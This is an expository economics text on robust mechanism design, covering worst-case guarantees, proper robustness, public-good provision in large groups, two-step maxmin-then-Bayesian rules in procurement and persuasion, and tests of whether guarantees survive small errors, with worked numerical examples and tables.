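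The same reasoning works for any number of agents (Proposition 13). Kambhampati first uses the averaging argument from the earlier models to show that the rule must treat agents alike, because swapping two agents' roles leaves the sorted list of profits unchanged. Production can therefore depend only on how many agents have the high value. Let Qₖ be its probability when k agents do, and let Sₖ be the surplus from production. The firm's profit is

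Sₖ × Qₖ − k × (θₕ − θₗ) × Qₖ₋₁.

The second term is the total rent of the k high-value agents. Each of them could report the low value and still get the good with probability Qₖ₋₁.

In the example, the profits with three, four and five high-value agents are 0.5Q₃, 1.5Q₄ − 4Q₃ and 2.5Q₅ − 5Q₄. Suppose the firm wants to earn at least t in each case:

1. With three high-value agents, it needs Q₃ to be at least 2t.
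2. With four, it needs Q₄ to be at least (t + 4 × 2t)/1.5, or 6t.
3. With five, it needs Q₅ to be at least (t + 5 × 6t)/2.5, or 12.4t.

No probability can exceed 1, so t is at most 1/12.4, or about 0.081. The firm can reach this amount only if all these requirements hold with equality, which determines the whole rule.

| Agents with the high value | Surplus from production | Probability of production | Expected payment by each high-value agent | Profit | Profit under the efficient rule |
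|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.081 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.484 | 0.323 | 0.081 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.081 | −2.5 |

The probability of production rises with every additional high-value agent, so the firm can charge each of them for the increase their report causes. But under this rule the firm often fails to produce a good worth producing. With four high-value agents, the expected surplus is 0.73 instead of 1.5.

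Only two beliefs are needed to support the rule. The first covers the profiles in which production isn't worth its cost. The second assigns probabilities of 0.860, 0.108 and 0.032 to there being three, four and five high-value agents. Under the second, the extra profit from producing more often with three high-value agents exactly offsets the extra rent the firm would have to leave the agents when there are four. Likewise, the extra profit from producing more often with four exactly offsets the extra rent when there are five.

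The efficient rule is also optimal for this list and earns the same 0.081 on average under the second belief. But the list is not adversarial to the efficient rule. Under that rule, the firm does worst at profiles with four or five high-value agents, so an adversarial list would have to begin with those profiles.

Most of the inefficiency comes from the guarantee rather than from the leximin comparisons that follow it. A rule that treats agents alike must have Q₄ of at most 0.5 to avoid a loss with five high-value agents, and Q₃ of at most 0.1875 to avoid a loss with four. The properly robust rule is close to these limits, with Q₄ at 0.484 and Q₃ at 0.161. The rule that requires all five agents to report 1 is also perfectly robust, but it produces far less often.

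### What happens in large groups

These limits become much tighter as the group grows. When the values are 1 and 0, the firm avoids a loss with k high-value agents only if Qₖ₋₁ ≤ (Sₖ/k)Qₖ. With a cost of 0.5 per head, Sₖ/k is at most 0.5, so each agent who has the low value instead of the high one at least halves the probability of production. A group with ten low-value agents gets the good with a probability below 0.001, however many high-value agents it has.

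Kambhampati gives the general bound as (1 − ρ)ᵐ, where m is the number of low-value agents and ρ is the share of high-value agents at which production breaks even. Proposition 14 follows from this bound and states that, for any fixed share of high-value agents below 100%, the probability of production shrinks to zero exponentially as the group grows. The table gives the probabilities for groups of three sizes, with the same values and cost per head as before.

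| Share of agents with the high value | 5 agents | 15 agents | 55 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.161 | 0.003 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 80% | 0.484 | 0.098 | 0.00014 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Production would be efficient in every cell of this table. With 55 agents, 44 of whom have the high value, it would create a surplus of 16.5, but it almost never occurs under the properly robust rule.

The halving argument relies only on the firm never losing money, so it applies to every robust rule. A rule that favours some agents may produce more often when those agents have high values, but its average probability of production over all profiles with m low-value agents can't exceed the same bound.

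### Earlier results with a known distribution

Economists had already found that public goods fail in large groups when the distribution of values is known. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied a firm that wants to build a polluting plant and must compensate the residents, each of whom can veto it. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered any yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. They required payments to balance the budget but did not assume that the organiser maximises profit. In both papers, agents' values are independent, and the probability that an efficient project goes ahead falls to zero as the number of agents grows.

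Virtual values explain why. Suppose each agent independently has the value 1 with probability 0.75 and the value 0 otherwise, and the cost per head is still 0.5. A high-value agent has a virtual value of 1 and a low-value agent has one of −3, because a high value is three times as likely as a low one. A profit-maximising firm produces only if the virtual values sum to at least the cost, which requires 87.5% of agents to have the high value. The expected share is 75%, so production becomes less likely as the group grows. With 55 agents, the firm produces 0.8% of the time, although production is efficient more than 99.9% of the time. Under the same distribution, the properly robust rule produces less than 0.1% of the time.

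This also explains why the result doesn't depend on the profit motive. In the example, the average virtual value is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and it equals the low value whatever the probability of a high value. In a large group, the most that anyone can collect per head is therefore close to the low value, which doesn't cover the cost.

The older results use weaker constraints than Kambhampati's. They require only that honest reporting be best on average over the other agents' types and that agents gain on average. Kambhampati's constraints hold at every type profile, and the conclusion concerns individual profiles instead of an average over a prior.

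The difference matters most when values are correlated. In Pesendorfer (1998), *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, residents' damages depend on a common factor that nobody observes, and the firm may pay residents but not charge them. In a large group, the firm's most profitable settlement is then efficient. It compensates residents who report high damage only when everyone does so, and the payment is large enough to make up for how rarely this happens. Residents with low damage think it very unlikely that everyone else will report high damage, so they gain almost nothing by exaggerating. Kambhampati's constraints rule out this scheme, because a resident with high damage gets nothing if the plant operates and a neighbour reports low damage.

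Some forms of correlation don't help even under the weaker constraints. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) considers agents who know a lot about their neighbours' values but almost nothing special about the group as a whole. If the rule depends only on how many agents make each report and not on who makes it, voluntary agreement fails in large groups. Lehrer and Neeman connect this to the slow reform of American oil fields, where many owners often drill into the same reservoir. As late as 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 80% of the fields in Texas had not fully combined their operations, despite general agreement that doing so was efficient.

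The results also depend on the cost. Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, note an exception when everyone is known to be willing to enter an even-chance lottery over who pays. Kambhampati's model excludes such cases because the cost per head exceeds the low value. Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, finds that production approaches the efficient level as the group grows if the cost does not depend on the number of participants and the efficient level is bounded.

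A fixed cost helps the properly robust rule much less. If the cost stays at 2.5 while the group grows to 55, the equal-profit calculation gives a production probability of 0.18 when 28 agents have the high value, compared with about 10⁻¹⁵ when the cost is 0.5 per head. But with the fixed cost, three high-value agents are enough to make production efficient. The firm has to cover its cost at every profile and can charge only for changes in the probability of production, so that probability has to keep rising until everyone has the high value.

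### What separates the efficient cases from the inefficient ones

In all three of Kambhampati's models, the allocation has to rise with an agent's type. The models differ in whether the seller's profit under the efficient rule also rises with type.

| Setting | Type profiles, from lower to higher | Profits under the efficient rule |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer choosing quality | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
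| Two bidders, even ties | (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 3) | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 |
| Public good, five agents | 2, 3, 4 and 5 high-value agents | 0, 0.5, −2.5, −2.5 |

In the first two settings, the list of beliefs that supports the efficient rule runs from low types to high types, and the low types are also less profitable.

For the public good, the efficient rule is still optimal for a list that starts with few high-value agents and moves to many. When the firm reaches the profile with three high-value agents, it produces for certain, because nothing earlier in the list discourages it. The probability of production can't fall as the number of high-value agents rises, so the firm must also produce with four or five. But this rule would lose the firm money in exactly the cases that the list puts last. A cautious firm puts those cases first, and to avoid losses there, it has to produce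 less often with three or four high-value agents.

Proper robustness therefore favours efficiency when the type profiles that are worst for the seller are also those in which agents value the good least. Kambhampati identifies this pattern by comparing three models with finitely many types, but does not prove it in general. For a new problem, a designer can start by calculating the seller's profit at each type profile under the efficient rule. If that profit is ever below the highest profit that any mechanism can guarantee, the efficient rule isn't robust, so it can't be properly robust.

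## Which priors justify the efficient rule, and what does it cost under others?

With one buyer, the efficient menu is the best choice for the list of beliefs (type 1, type 2, type 3), but not for any ordinary prior that gives every type some probability. Most of the theory of selling to buyers with private information uses ordinary priors, so Kambhampati translates the list into a sequence of them.

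### From a list of beliefs to ordinary priors

Take a list of three beliefs and two numbers, r₁ and r₂, between 0 and 1. Give the first belief a weight of 1 − r₁. Of the remaining r₁, give a share 1 − r₂ to the second belief and a share r₂ to the third. Longer lists work the same way. For the list type 1, type 2, type 3, this produces the prior

ρ(1) = 1 − r₁, ρ(2) = r₁(1 − r₂), ρ(3) = r₁r₂.

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.1, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. As r₁ and r₂ shrink, each type becomes much rarer than the one below it.

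Kambhampati's Proposition 1 connects these priors to the list. If a mechanism m is optimal for the list and a rival m′ is not, then along any sequence of priors in which the r's shrink to zero, m has the higher expected profit from some point on. Conversely, a mechanism that eventually beats every non-optimal rival in this way is optimal for the list.

Suppose m and m′ tie under the first few beliefs, and then m does better by some amount B under the next. Under later beliefs m′ may do better, but by at most W. If r is the share of the remaining weight on those later beliefs, m is ahead on average whenever (1 − r)B > rW, which is true for any small enough r.

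For example, the efficient menu and the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 both earn 0.5 from type 1. The efficient menu earns 0.5 more from type 2 and 1 less from type 3, so its expected profit is higher whenever r₂ is below 1/3, whatever r₁ is.

Kambhampati takes Proposition 1 from *How Proper is Sequential Equilibrium?* (1997) by Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, and the paper's 2025 version adds that it follows almost immediately from an earlier result by Blume and colleagues. Conversely, Blume and colleagues also proved that any sequence of priors over finitely many states contains a subsequence that fits the formula above for some list. A list of beliefs therefore compactly describes how a sequence of priors behaves in the limit.

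### The priors in the three-type example

Under the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the inverse hazard rate is 0.10/0.90 at type 1 and 0.01/0.09 at type 2. Both equal 1/9, so the Bayesian formula lowers the quality for each of these types by 1/9. The best menu has qualities 0.89, 1.89 and 3 at prices 0.89, 2.89 and 6.22. Its expected profit is 0.561, compared with 0.555 for the efficient menu.

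The next table sets r₁ and r₂ equal to each other and reduces them together.

| r₁ and r₂ | Probabilities of types 1, 2, 3 | Best qualities | Best expected profit | Efficient menu's expected profit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.57, 1.57, 3 | 0.779 | 0.695 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.89, 1.89, 3 | 0.561 | 0.555 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.99, 0.0099, 0.0001 | 0.99, 1.99, 3 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.01% |

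As the inverse hazard rates shrink, the shortfall shrinks faster than the distortions. In this example, offering type 1 or type 2 the efficient quality costs the seller the type's probability times half the square of its inverse hazard rate. Dividing the inverse hazard rate by ten therefore divides the shortfall by about a hundred.

Proposition 1 compares the efficient menu with one fixed rival at a time, so it is consistent with the table, where a different menu beats the efficient one in each row. The menu with qualities 0.89, 1.89 and 3 beats the efficient menu when r₁ and r₂ are 0.1 but loses to it once they fall below about 0.053. By then, a menu with smaller distortions beats the efficient one. How small r₁ and r₂ must be for the efficient menu to win depends on the rival.

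With finitely many menus, one of these points would be the last, and beyond it the efficient menu would do better than all the others at once. For example, if the seller can change quality only in steps of 0.1, the smallest cut to type 1's or type 2's quality costs 0.005 on each buyer of that type and gains 0.1 on each buyer of a higher type. The cut raises profit only if the inverse hazard rate is above 0.05. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.04, the rates are about 0.042, so the efficient menu is exactly optimal.

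Swinkels and colleagues draw a similar distinction for games. Proper equilibrium requires strategies to be optimal along a sequence of trembles, while sequential equilibrium, a concept for games played in stages, requires them to be optimal only in the limit. Without the quality steps, the efficient menu is properly robust in Kambhampati's sense but optimal only in the limit.

In their paper on choice, Blume and colleagues also write such beliefs as a single probability distribution that uses infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. If types 2 and 3 have infinitesimal probabilities, a seller who cuts type 1's quality by any ordinary amount loses an ordinary amount and gains only an infinitesimal one. The efficient menu is then exactly optimal, but no sales record could produce such a probability.

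### Why rare high types are not enough

A large majority of type 1 buyers is not enough to make the efficient menu optimal. If the probabilities of types 1, 2 and 3 are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the inverse hazard rate is 0.02 at type 1 but 1 at type 2, and the best qualities are 0.98, 1 and 3. Making types 2 and 3 rarer in equal proportion brings type 1's quality closer to 1 but leaves type 2's at 1. In the limit, these priors correspond to a list that begins with type 1 and then treats types 2 and 3 as equally likely, and the best menu for that list has qualities 1, 1 and 3.

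The cut in a type's quality also depends on the gap to the next type. It equals the inverse hazard rate multiplied by that gap, which is 1 throughout the running example. If the highest type is 10 instead of 3 and the probabilities are still 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the gap above type 2 is 8, and the best quality for type 2 is 1.11 instead of 1.89. The efficient menu then earns 4.5% less than the best one. To bring the cut back to 1/9, type 2 would have to be 72 times as likely as the highest type.

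### What the efficient menu costs under other priors

The next table compares the efficient menu with the Bayesian menu for equally likely types, the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3, and the menu that is best for the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Qualities | Profits from types 1, 2, 3 | Guarantee | Expected profit, equal probabilities | Expected profit, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
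| 0, 1, 3 (best for equal probabilities) | 0, 1.5, 3.5 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.170 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.520 |
| 0.89, 1.89, 3 (best for 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01) | 0.49, 1.10, 1.72 | 0.49 | 1.11 | 0.561 |
| 1, 2, 3 (efficient) | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.555 |

When the types are equally likely, the efficient menu earns 0.67 less than the optimal menu. Of this loss, 0.5 comes from guaranteeing a profit of 0.5, since no menu with that guarantee earns more than 1.17. The seller loses the other 0.17 by protecting her profit on type 2 at the expense of her profit on type 3.

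The seller could recover some of the loss with the menu in the third row, which earns more than the efficient menu under both priors. A strict maxmin seller still rejects it because its guarantee is 0.006 lower.

The Bayesian menu can be the more expensive mistake. If the seller posts it because she thinks the types are equally likely, but the true probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, she earns 0.17 instead of a possible 0.561.

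The efficient menu earns more than the Bayesian menu in the first row when the probability of type 1 exceeds the probability of type 2 plus four times the probability of type 3. It earns more than the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 when type 2 is more than twice as common as type 3. These two conditions are much weaker than the limiting priors, and a seller with even rough sales data may be able to check them.

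The efficient menu collects at least a third of the surplus available from each type, so it earns at least a third of what a seller who knew the distribution could earn. This guaranteed share shrinks as the list of types grows. If the types run from 1 to 10 in steps of 1, the efficient menu earns 5 from a type 10 buyer who would have paid enough for a profit of 50, so the guaranteed share is a tenth.

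### Are these beliefs about buyers?

A seller who chooses the efficient menu acts as if she holds the beliefs identified in Proposition 1, but the proposition gives no reason to hold them. The trembles that justify the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 are priors of the same kind, with type 3 much more common than type 2, so the choice between the two menus depends on which priors the seller finds more plausible.

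The order of the list reflects the seller's priorities, and the priors would be odd if taken literally as forecasts. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, the seller expects only 2% of her profit to come from types 2 and 3, yet she designs a separate product for each.

The public good example shows more clearly that the beliefs come from the mechanism and not from facts about the agents. With five agents and a cost of 0.5 per head, the belief that supports the properly robust rule assigns probabilities of 0.860, 0.108 and 0.032 to three, four and five agents having the high value. If the cost falls to 0.4 per head, the same formula gives 0.741, 0.185 and 0.074. The beliefs that justify the firm's rule change with its costs, even though the firm has learned nothing new about how much the agents want the good.

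In that model, the justifying prior doesn't need to be a limit. Kambhampati notes that the properly robust rule is exactly optimal for any mixture of its two beliefs that gives both positive weight. But the efficient rule is optimal for the same prior, so a Bayesian who holds it is indifferent between the two rules, and only concern about the worst case gives a reason to choose between them. The priors that support the auction with even ties also don't favour one rule for ties over another.

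For one buyer, the list has only one optimal menu, so the priors single out the efficient menu in the limit. A seller can also compare the priors with her records, which she could not do with an abstract preference for caution. If about a tenth of her buyers are above the lowest type, and about a tenth of those are of type 3, efficient qualities cost her about 1% of the profit she could have earned. If the three types are equally common, efficient qualities cost her 40%.

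## Can a seller keep both a best guess and the guarantee?

When the three types are equally common, the efficient menu earns a seller 1 on average, but she could earn 1.67. A seller whose sales records suggest that the types are about equally common may not want to give up that much, but she may not trust the records enough to post the Bayesian menu, which guarantees nothing. As a compromise, she can first find every menu with the highest guarantee, then pick the one among them with the highest expected profit under her best guess about the distribution.

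In the running example, the first step fixes type 1's offer at quality 1 for a price of 1 and requires a profit of at least 0.5 from the other types. In the second step, the seller chooses type 2's quality with the Bayesian formula, 2 − ρ₃/ρ₂, using the probabilities from her best guess. If the formula gives less than 1, she uses 1, because quality can't fall as the type rises. Type 3 gets quality 3. Every menu chosen this way earns at least 0.5 from types 2 and 3, so the guarantee holds.

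| Best guess for types 1, 2, 3 | Bayesian qualities | Two-step qualities | Expected profit, Bayesian | Expected profit, two-step | Expected profit, efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.33, 1.67, 3 | 1, 1.67, 3 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 2.70 | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.89, 1.89, 3 | 1, 1.89, 3 | 0.561 | 0.556 | 0.555 |

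When the types are equally likely, only type 1's quality changes, rising from 0 to 1. The seller now earns 0.5 from type 1 instead of nothing, but she must charge types 2 and 3 one unit less each, so her average profit falls by 0.5.

### The rule as a list of beliefs

The two-step rule in this example is the same as optimising for a list of two beliefs, first certainty that the buyer is type 1 and then the seller's best guess. If the guess gives every type some probability, the resulting menu is perfectly robust. The menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 is therefore perfectly robust, but it isn't properly robust, because types 2 and 3 enter the list together even though type 2 earns the seller much less than type 3. No guess that gives every type some probability leads to the efficient menu, which needs a list of three beliefs.

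The match with two beliefs isn't always exact. In the earlier example of a public good that costs 0.5 and serves two agents, suppose the firm's best guess gives probability 0.4 to each profile with one high-value agent, and 0.1 each to the profiles with two and with none. Under this guess, the firm would like to produce whenever anyone has the high value, earning 0.5 with one high-value agent and losing 0.5 with two. A list that starts with certainty of two low-value agents and then uses the guess leads to this plan, because the first belief gives the profile with the loss probability zero. The two-step rule excludes the plan because it can lose money, while the firm can guarantee zero. The firm instead produces with a lower probability when only one agent has the high value, for example 0.75, which is just low enough to avoid the loss.

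In an auction, the two-step rule can lead to efficiency without a cautious second belief. Suppose two bidders independently have values of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A Bayesian auctioneer sells to the highest bidder unless both values are 1, in which case she keeps the object. The guarantee requires her to sell in that case too, so she runs an efficient auction and earns 1.89 on average. The only difference from proper robustness is that her best guess does not determine how she breaks ties.

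### An earlier use in persuasion

Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan proposed the two-step rule in a 2022 paper on persuasion, *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best*. In a persuasion problem, a sender chooses what information to give a receiver, who then acts on it. The sender can't control what else the receiver might learn. According to *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026), Dworczak and Pavan's sender first finds the disclosure rules that are best in the worst case, then picks from these the one that is best under her original objective. *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (2023) credits Hu and Weng with a similar rule in 2021, for a sender who is unsure what the receiver already knows.

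For example, suppose a prosecutor chooses what evidence to show a judge. The defendant is innocent, guilty of a minor offence or guilty of a serious one. The judge acquits if guilt is less likely than innocence, gives a short sentence if the offence was certainly minor, and otherwise gives a long sentence. The prosecutor values a long sentence at 2, a short one at 1 and an acquittal at 0.

In the worst case, an unexpected witness gives the judge more information. If the prosecutor's evidence leaves any doubt between innocence and guilt, the witness could add just enough doubt to get some guilty defendants acquitted. So every worst-case optimal rule separates the innocent from the guilty. But the prosecutor can safely leave the judge unsure which offence a guilty defendant committed, because if the witness reveals it, she does no worse than if she had revealed it herself. If she thinks a witness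 is unlikely, she chooses in the second step to stay silent about the offence, because without a witness she then gets a long sentence for every guilty defendant.

### Buying from a supplier with unknown costs

*Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) applies the rule to a buyer, such as a government, that purchases from a supplier with private costs. A designer with a conjectured model writes the contract, but an authority that doesn't trust the model has to approve it, and it approves only contracts with the highest guarantee. The paper mentions the oil and gas sector, where contracts must remain viable under conservative price assumptions.

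The earlier version of the paper, Mishra, Patil and Pavan's *Robust Procurement Design* (2025), presented the buyer as having a model of her own that she didn't fully trust. The need for a supervisor's approval was only an alternative interpretation. By July 2026, the supervisor's approval had become the main interpretation and the buyer's distrust of her own model the alternative. The mathematical problem and the main results are the same in both versions.

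Suppose q units are worth 6q − q²/2 to the buyer, and the supplier's cost per unit, θ, lies between 1 and 3. The designer's best guess is that all these costs are equally likely. The efficient quantity at cost θ is 6 − θ.

David Baron and Roger Myerson solved the Bayesian version of this problem in 1982. The buyer saves on the rents of low-cost suppliers by adding a markup to each supplier's cost when deciding how much to buy, just as the seller saves on the rents of higher types. The markup is F(θ)/f(θ), the share of suppliers with lower costs divided by the density of suppliers at θ. In the example, this markup is θ − 1, so the buyer buys 7 − 2θ units. That is the efficient 5 units at cost 1, but only 1 unit at cost 3, where 3 units would be efficient.

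The guarantee changes the bottom of this schedule:

1. The most surplus available from a supplier with a cost of 3 is 4.5, from a purchase of 3 units. No contract guarantees more, and a contract guarantees 4.5 only if it purchases exactly 3 units from this supplier and pays exactly 9.
2. Purchases can't fall as the cost falls, or a low-cost supplier would claim a high cost. So the buyer must purchase at least 3 units from every supplier.
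3. Subject to this floor, the designer wants to stay as close as possible to the Bayesian quantity at each cost. The best schedule is therefore the larger of 7 − 2θ and 3. Every supplier with a cost between 2 and 3 gets the same contract, 3 units for 9.

The buyer must also get at least 4.5 at every lower cost. When the cost falls slightly, the supplier's rent rises by exactly the amount saved on the existing units, so the buyer gains only the value of any extra units minus their cost. Extra units are worth more than they cost as long as the buyer purchases no more than the efficient quantity. The schedule with the floor never exceeds that quantity, so the buyer's net benefit never falls as the cost falls.

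| Rule | Units bought at costs 1, 2, 3 | Buyer's net benefit at costs 1, 2, 3 | Guarantee | Expected net benefit under the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Myerson | 5, 3, 1 | 6.5, 5.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.17 |
| Baron and Myerson with a floor | 5, 3, 3 | 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.83 |
| Efficient | 5, 4, 3 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.50 |
| 3 units for 9, whatever the cost | 3, 3, 3 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.50 |

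Baron and Myerson's rule cuts purchases from expensive suppliers to reduce the rents paid to cheap ones. If expensive suppliers are more common than the designer thinks, the buyer loses more from these cuts and saves less. The floor protects against this mistake. It also makes the quantities efficient at both ends of the range of costs, as in a perfectly robust menu.

The schedule with the floor dominates the efficient one because it gives the buyer the same net benefit at costs of 2 or more and a higher one at lower costs. This fits the earlier finding that the efficient menu is dominated when types fill an interval. Mishra and colleagues show that the schedule with the floor is itself undominated whenever it solves the two-step problem.

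A supplement to the paper also lets the authority accept any contract that secures a given fraction of the highest guarantee. In the example, an authority that accepts 90% of the guarantee, or 4.05, lowers the floor from 3 units to about 2.05. The expected net benefit under the best guess rises from 4.83 to 5.12, which recovers most of the benefit lost by requiring the full guarantee. Similarly, if the seller in the running example thinks the types are equally common and accepts a guarantee of 0.45 instead of 0.5, she can cut type 1's quality to 0.68 and raise her average profit from 1.17 to 1.36.

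### When the value of the good is uncertain too

So far the buyer has known what the good is worth. Now suppose the best guess is still 6q − q²/2, but the value could be as low as 5q − q²/2, and the buyer has to fix the quantities before finding out. The highest guarantee is now 2, which is the buyer's payoff from buying 2 units from a supplier with a cost of 3 when the value is low. The floor falls to 2 units.

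With this floor, the schedule no longer keeps the guarantee. At a cost of 1, the buyer purchases 5 units and pays 11.25, of which 6.25 is rent. If the value is low, those 5 units are worth 12.5, so the buyer is left with 1.25 instead of 2. Because the designer is optimistic, the buyer purchases too much from low-cost suppliers and pays them too much rent.

Cutting purchases from suppliers with intermediate costs helps because the rent of each cheaper supplier depends on those purchases. Under the best schedule that keeps the guarantee, the buyer purchases about 0.17 units less from suppliers with costs between 1.24 and 2.41, and never more than 4.34 units from any supplier. This lowers the expected net benefit under the best guess only from 5.125 to 5.105.

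In this example the guarantee fails at the lowest cost, so the cuts reach even the cheapest suppliers. In Mishra and colleagues' general result, the cuts start at the cost where the schedule with the floor would leave the buyer worst off. Suppliers with lower costs sell the Bayesian quantity, the most expensive suppliers sell the floor quantity, and those in between sell less than the Bayesian quantity. The worst case falls at an intermediate cost when, for example, the lowest possible demand is close to the conjectured demand at low prices but well below it at higher ones.

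Uncertainty about how common each cost is leads the buyer to purchase more from high-cost suppliers, while uncertainty about the good's value leads it to purchase less from suppliers with mid-range costs.

### Regulating prices or quantities

If the supplier sells to the public, a regulator can set its price instead of its quantity and let customers decide how much to buy. If the prior is known, setting the price is always better, because the quantity then adjusts to the true demand.

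Mishra and colleagues find that the best price under the two-step rule is the cost plus the Baron and Myerson markup, capped at the highest possible cost. In the example, the price is 2θ − 1, up to a maximum of 3. This schedule doesn't depend on the regulator's guess about demand or on which other demands the regulator considers possible. The payment to the supplier does depend on actual demand, so that no supplier loses by taking part or gains by misreporting its cost. The supplier's rent also varies with demand. In the example, a supplier with a cost of 1 earns 7 if the guess is right, but 5 if demand is as low as possible.

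Setting prices and setting quantities have the same highest guarantee, because in the worst case both lead to the efficient quantity for the lowest demand and highest cost. But in the example, setting quantities does better under the best guess, with an expected net benefit of 5.105 compared with 4.83 for prices. If the guess about demand is right, customers buy 3 units at a price of 3, while a regulator who sets quantities can hold expensive suppliers to the floor of 2. Baron and Myerson's rule would buy even less from the most expensive suppliers, so the price cap makes the public buy too much from them.

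Prices do better when demand at the highest cost is certain but demand at lower prices isn't. The cap then causes no extra overbuying, and a regulator who sets prices doesn't have to cut purchases from suppliers with intermediate costs to protect against low demand. More generally, Mishra and colleagues show that quantities are better when the markups are large compared with the gap between the conjectured and lowest demands, and that prices are better when the markups are small enough. With large markups, the designer wants to buy little anyway, so there is less danger of overbuying.

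### Should later beliefs come from evidence or from caution?

The two-step rule and proper robustness both begin with the worst case, but they choose the next belief differently. Mishra and colleagues take it from the seller's model, which she has before she compares contracts. Kambhampati takes it from her profits, ranking types that would hurt her more ahead of types that would hurt her less. As a result, a seller who uses her best guess still worsens type 2's product to save on type 3's rent, as a Bayesian would, while a seller who remains cautious does not.

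The seller has the strongest reason to use evidence when she has promised the guarantee to somebody else, such as a lender. She can then use her sales records to earn more without weakening the promise.

The two-step rule is harder to defend for one person who doubts her own model. She refuses to lower her guarantee by even a cent, however much she would gain under her model, and then trusts the same model completely when she chooses type 2's quality. Pavan calls the two interpretations equivalent, and mathematically they are, since both lead to the same contract. But only the approval story explains this sudden change in trust.

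She could reply that the model doesn't have to be very accurate at the second step. The menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 earns more than the efficient menu unless type 2 is at least twice as common as type 3. If her records show that the two types are equally common, they would have to be badly wrong before she regretted relying on them. Her records could never justify the first step in the same way, because that step protects the profit she would make if every buyer were of type 1.

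A seller with a new product has no such records. Her guess that the types are equally common may only mean that she can't tell them apart, and she would have guessed differently if she had divided buyers into types another way. Kambhampati's argument that she should worry more about the less profitable type is stronger in her case, since she has no better information.

A seller could also give less weight to an alternative model the further it is from her own, as in the literature on robust control. Mishra and colleagues contrast this approach with their rule, in which every distribution the authority considers possible, however far-fetched, counts equally in the first step, and only the designer's own counts in the second.

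## Do the results survive small errors in the list of types or beliefs?

The seller in the running example doesn't know how common types 1, 2 and 3 are, but she is certain that no other type exists. Suppose she is slightly wrong, and a buyer's type is 0.99 instead of 1. The efficient menu offers quality 1 at price 1, quality 2 at price 3 and quality 3 at price 6. This buyer values the three qualities at 0.99, 1.98 and 2.97, so he refuses every offer. If all buyers have this type, the menu earns nothing instead of the guaranteed 0.5.

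In every robust menu, type 1 gains nothing from its best offer, so a buyer who values quality slightly less, such as type 0.99, would lose by accepting any offer. Adding a cheaper product doesn't help, because type 1 would gain from any product that type 0.99 is willing to buy. Type 1 would switch to it, and the seller would earn less than 0.5 from type 1.

Small errors in the probabilities do much less damage. Suppose a seller uses the two-step rule with probabilities of 0.3 for type 2 and 0.1 for type 3, so she offers type 2 a quality of 1.67. If the true probabilities are 0.28 and 0.12, the best quality is 1.57, and she loses about 0.001 per buyer.

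### When is a guarantee itself robust?

*Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) proposes a test for this kind of failure. A guarantee passes if any amount by which expected profit falls below it shrinks to zero as the distribution approaches the candidate set. Two distributions are close if one can be turned into the other by moving most buyers' types slightly and a small share of them by any amount.

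Every guarantee passes the test when the candidate set contains every distribution, because nothing lies outside it. In the running example, the seller considers every distribution over types 1, 2 and 3 possible. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, whether the guarantee passes depends on what the types represent. If no other types can exist, it passes automatically. But if the list approximates a continuous scale such as willingness to pay, a market in which every buyer has type 0.99 is close to one in which every buyer has type 1, and the guarantee of 0.5 fails.

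They prove that this failure is general when a seller faces one buyer and every type has slightly weaker types nearby. If a mechanism and a worst-case distribution form a saddle point, the distribution covers only finitely many types, and the guarantee is positive, then the guarantee fails. At least one of the profitable types must gain nothing from trade, since otherwise the seller could charge them all slightly more. Any slightly weaker type then pays nothing, so if Nature replaces the first type with the weaker one, the seller loses all her profit from it. In the running example, the worst-case distribution puts probability 1 on type 1, so she loses the whole 0.5.

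### Which published mechanisms pass?

Ball and Kattwinkel apply the test to well-known results on pricing, contracts, persuasion and delegation. The table gives their verdicts on several of them.

| Problem | What the designer knows | Best worst-case mechanism | Does the guarantee pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one good | The median value | A price equal to the median | No |
| Selling one good | The average value and a limit on the average squared value | A random price | Yes |
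| Selling one good with least regret | Values lie between 0 and 1 | A random price from 0.368 to 1 | Yes |
| Selling one good with least regret | Values lie between 0.5 and 1 | A random price, equal to 0.5 with probability 0.31 | No |
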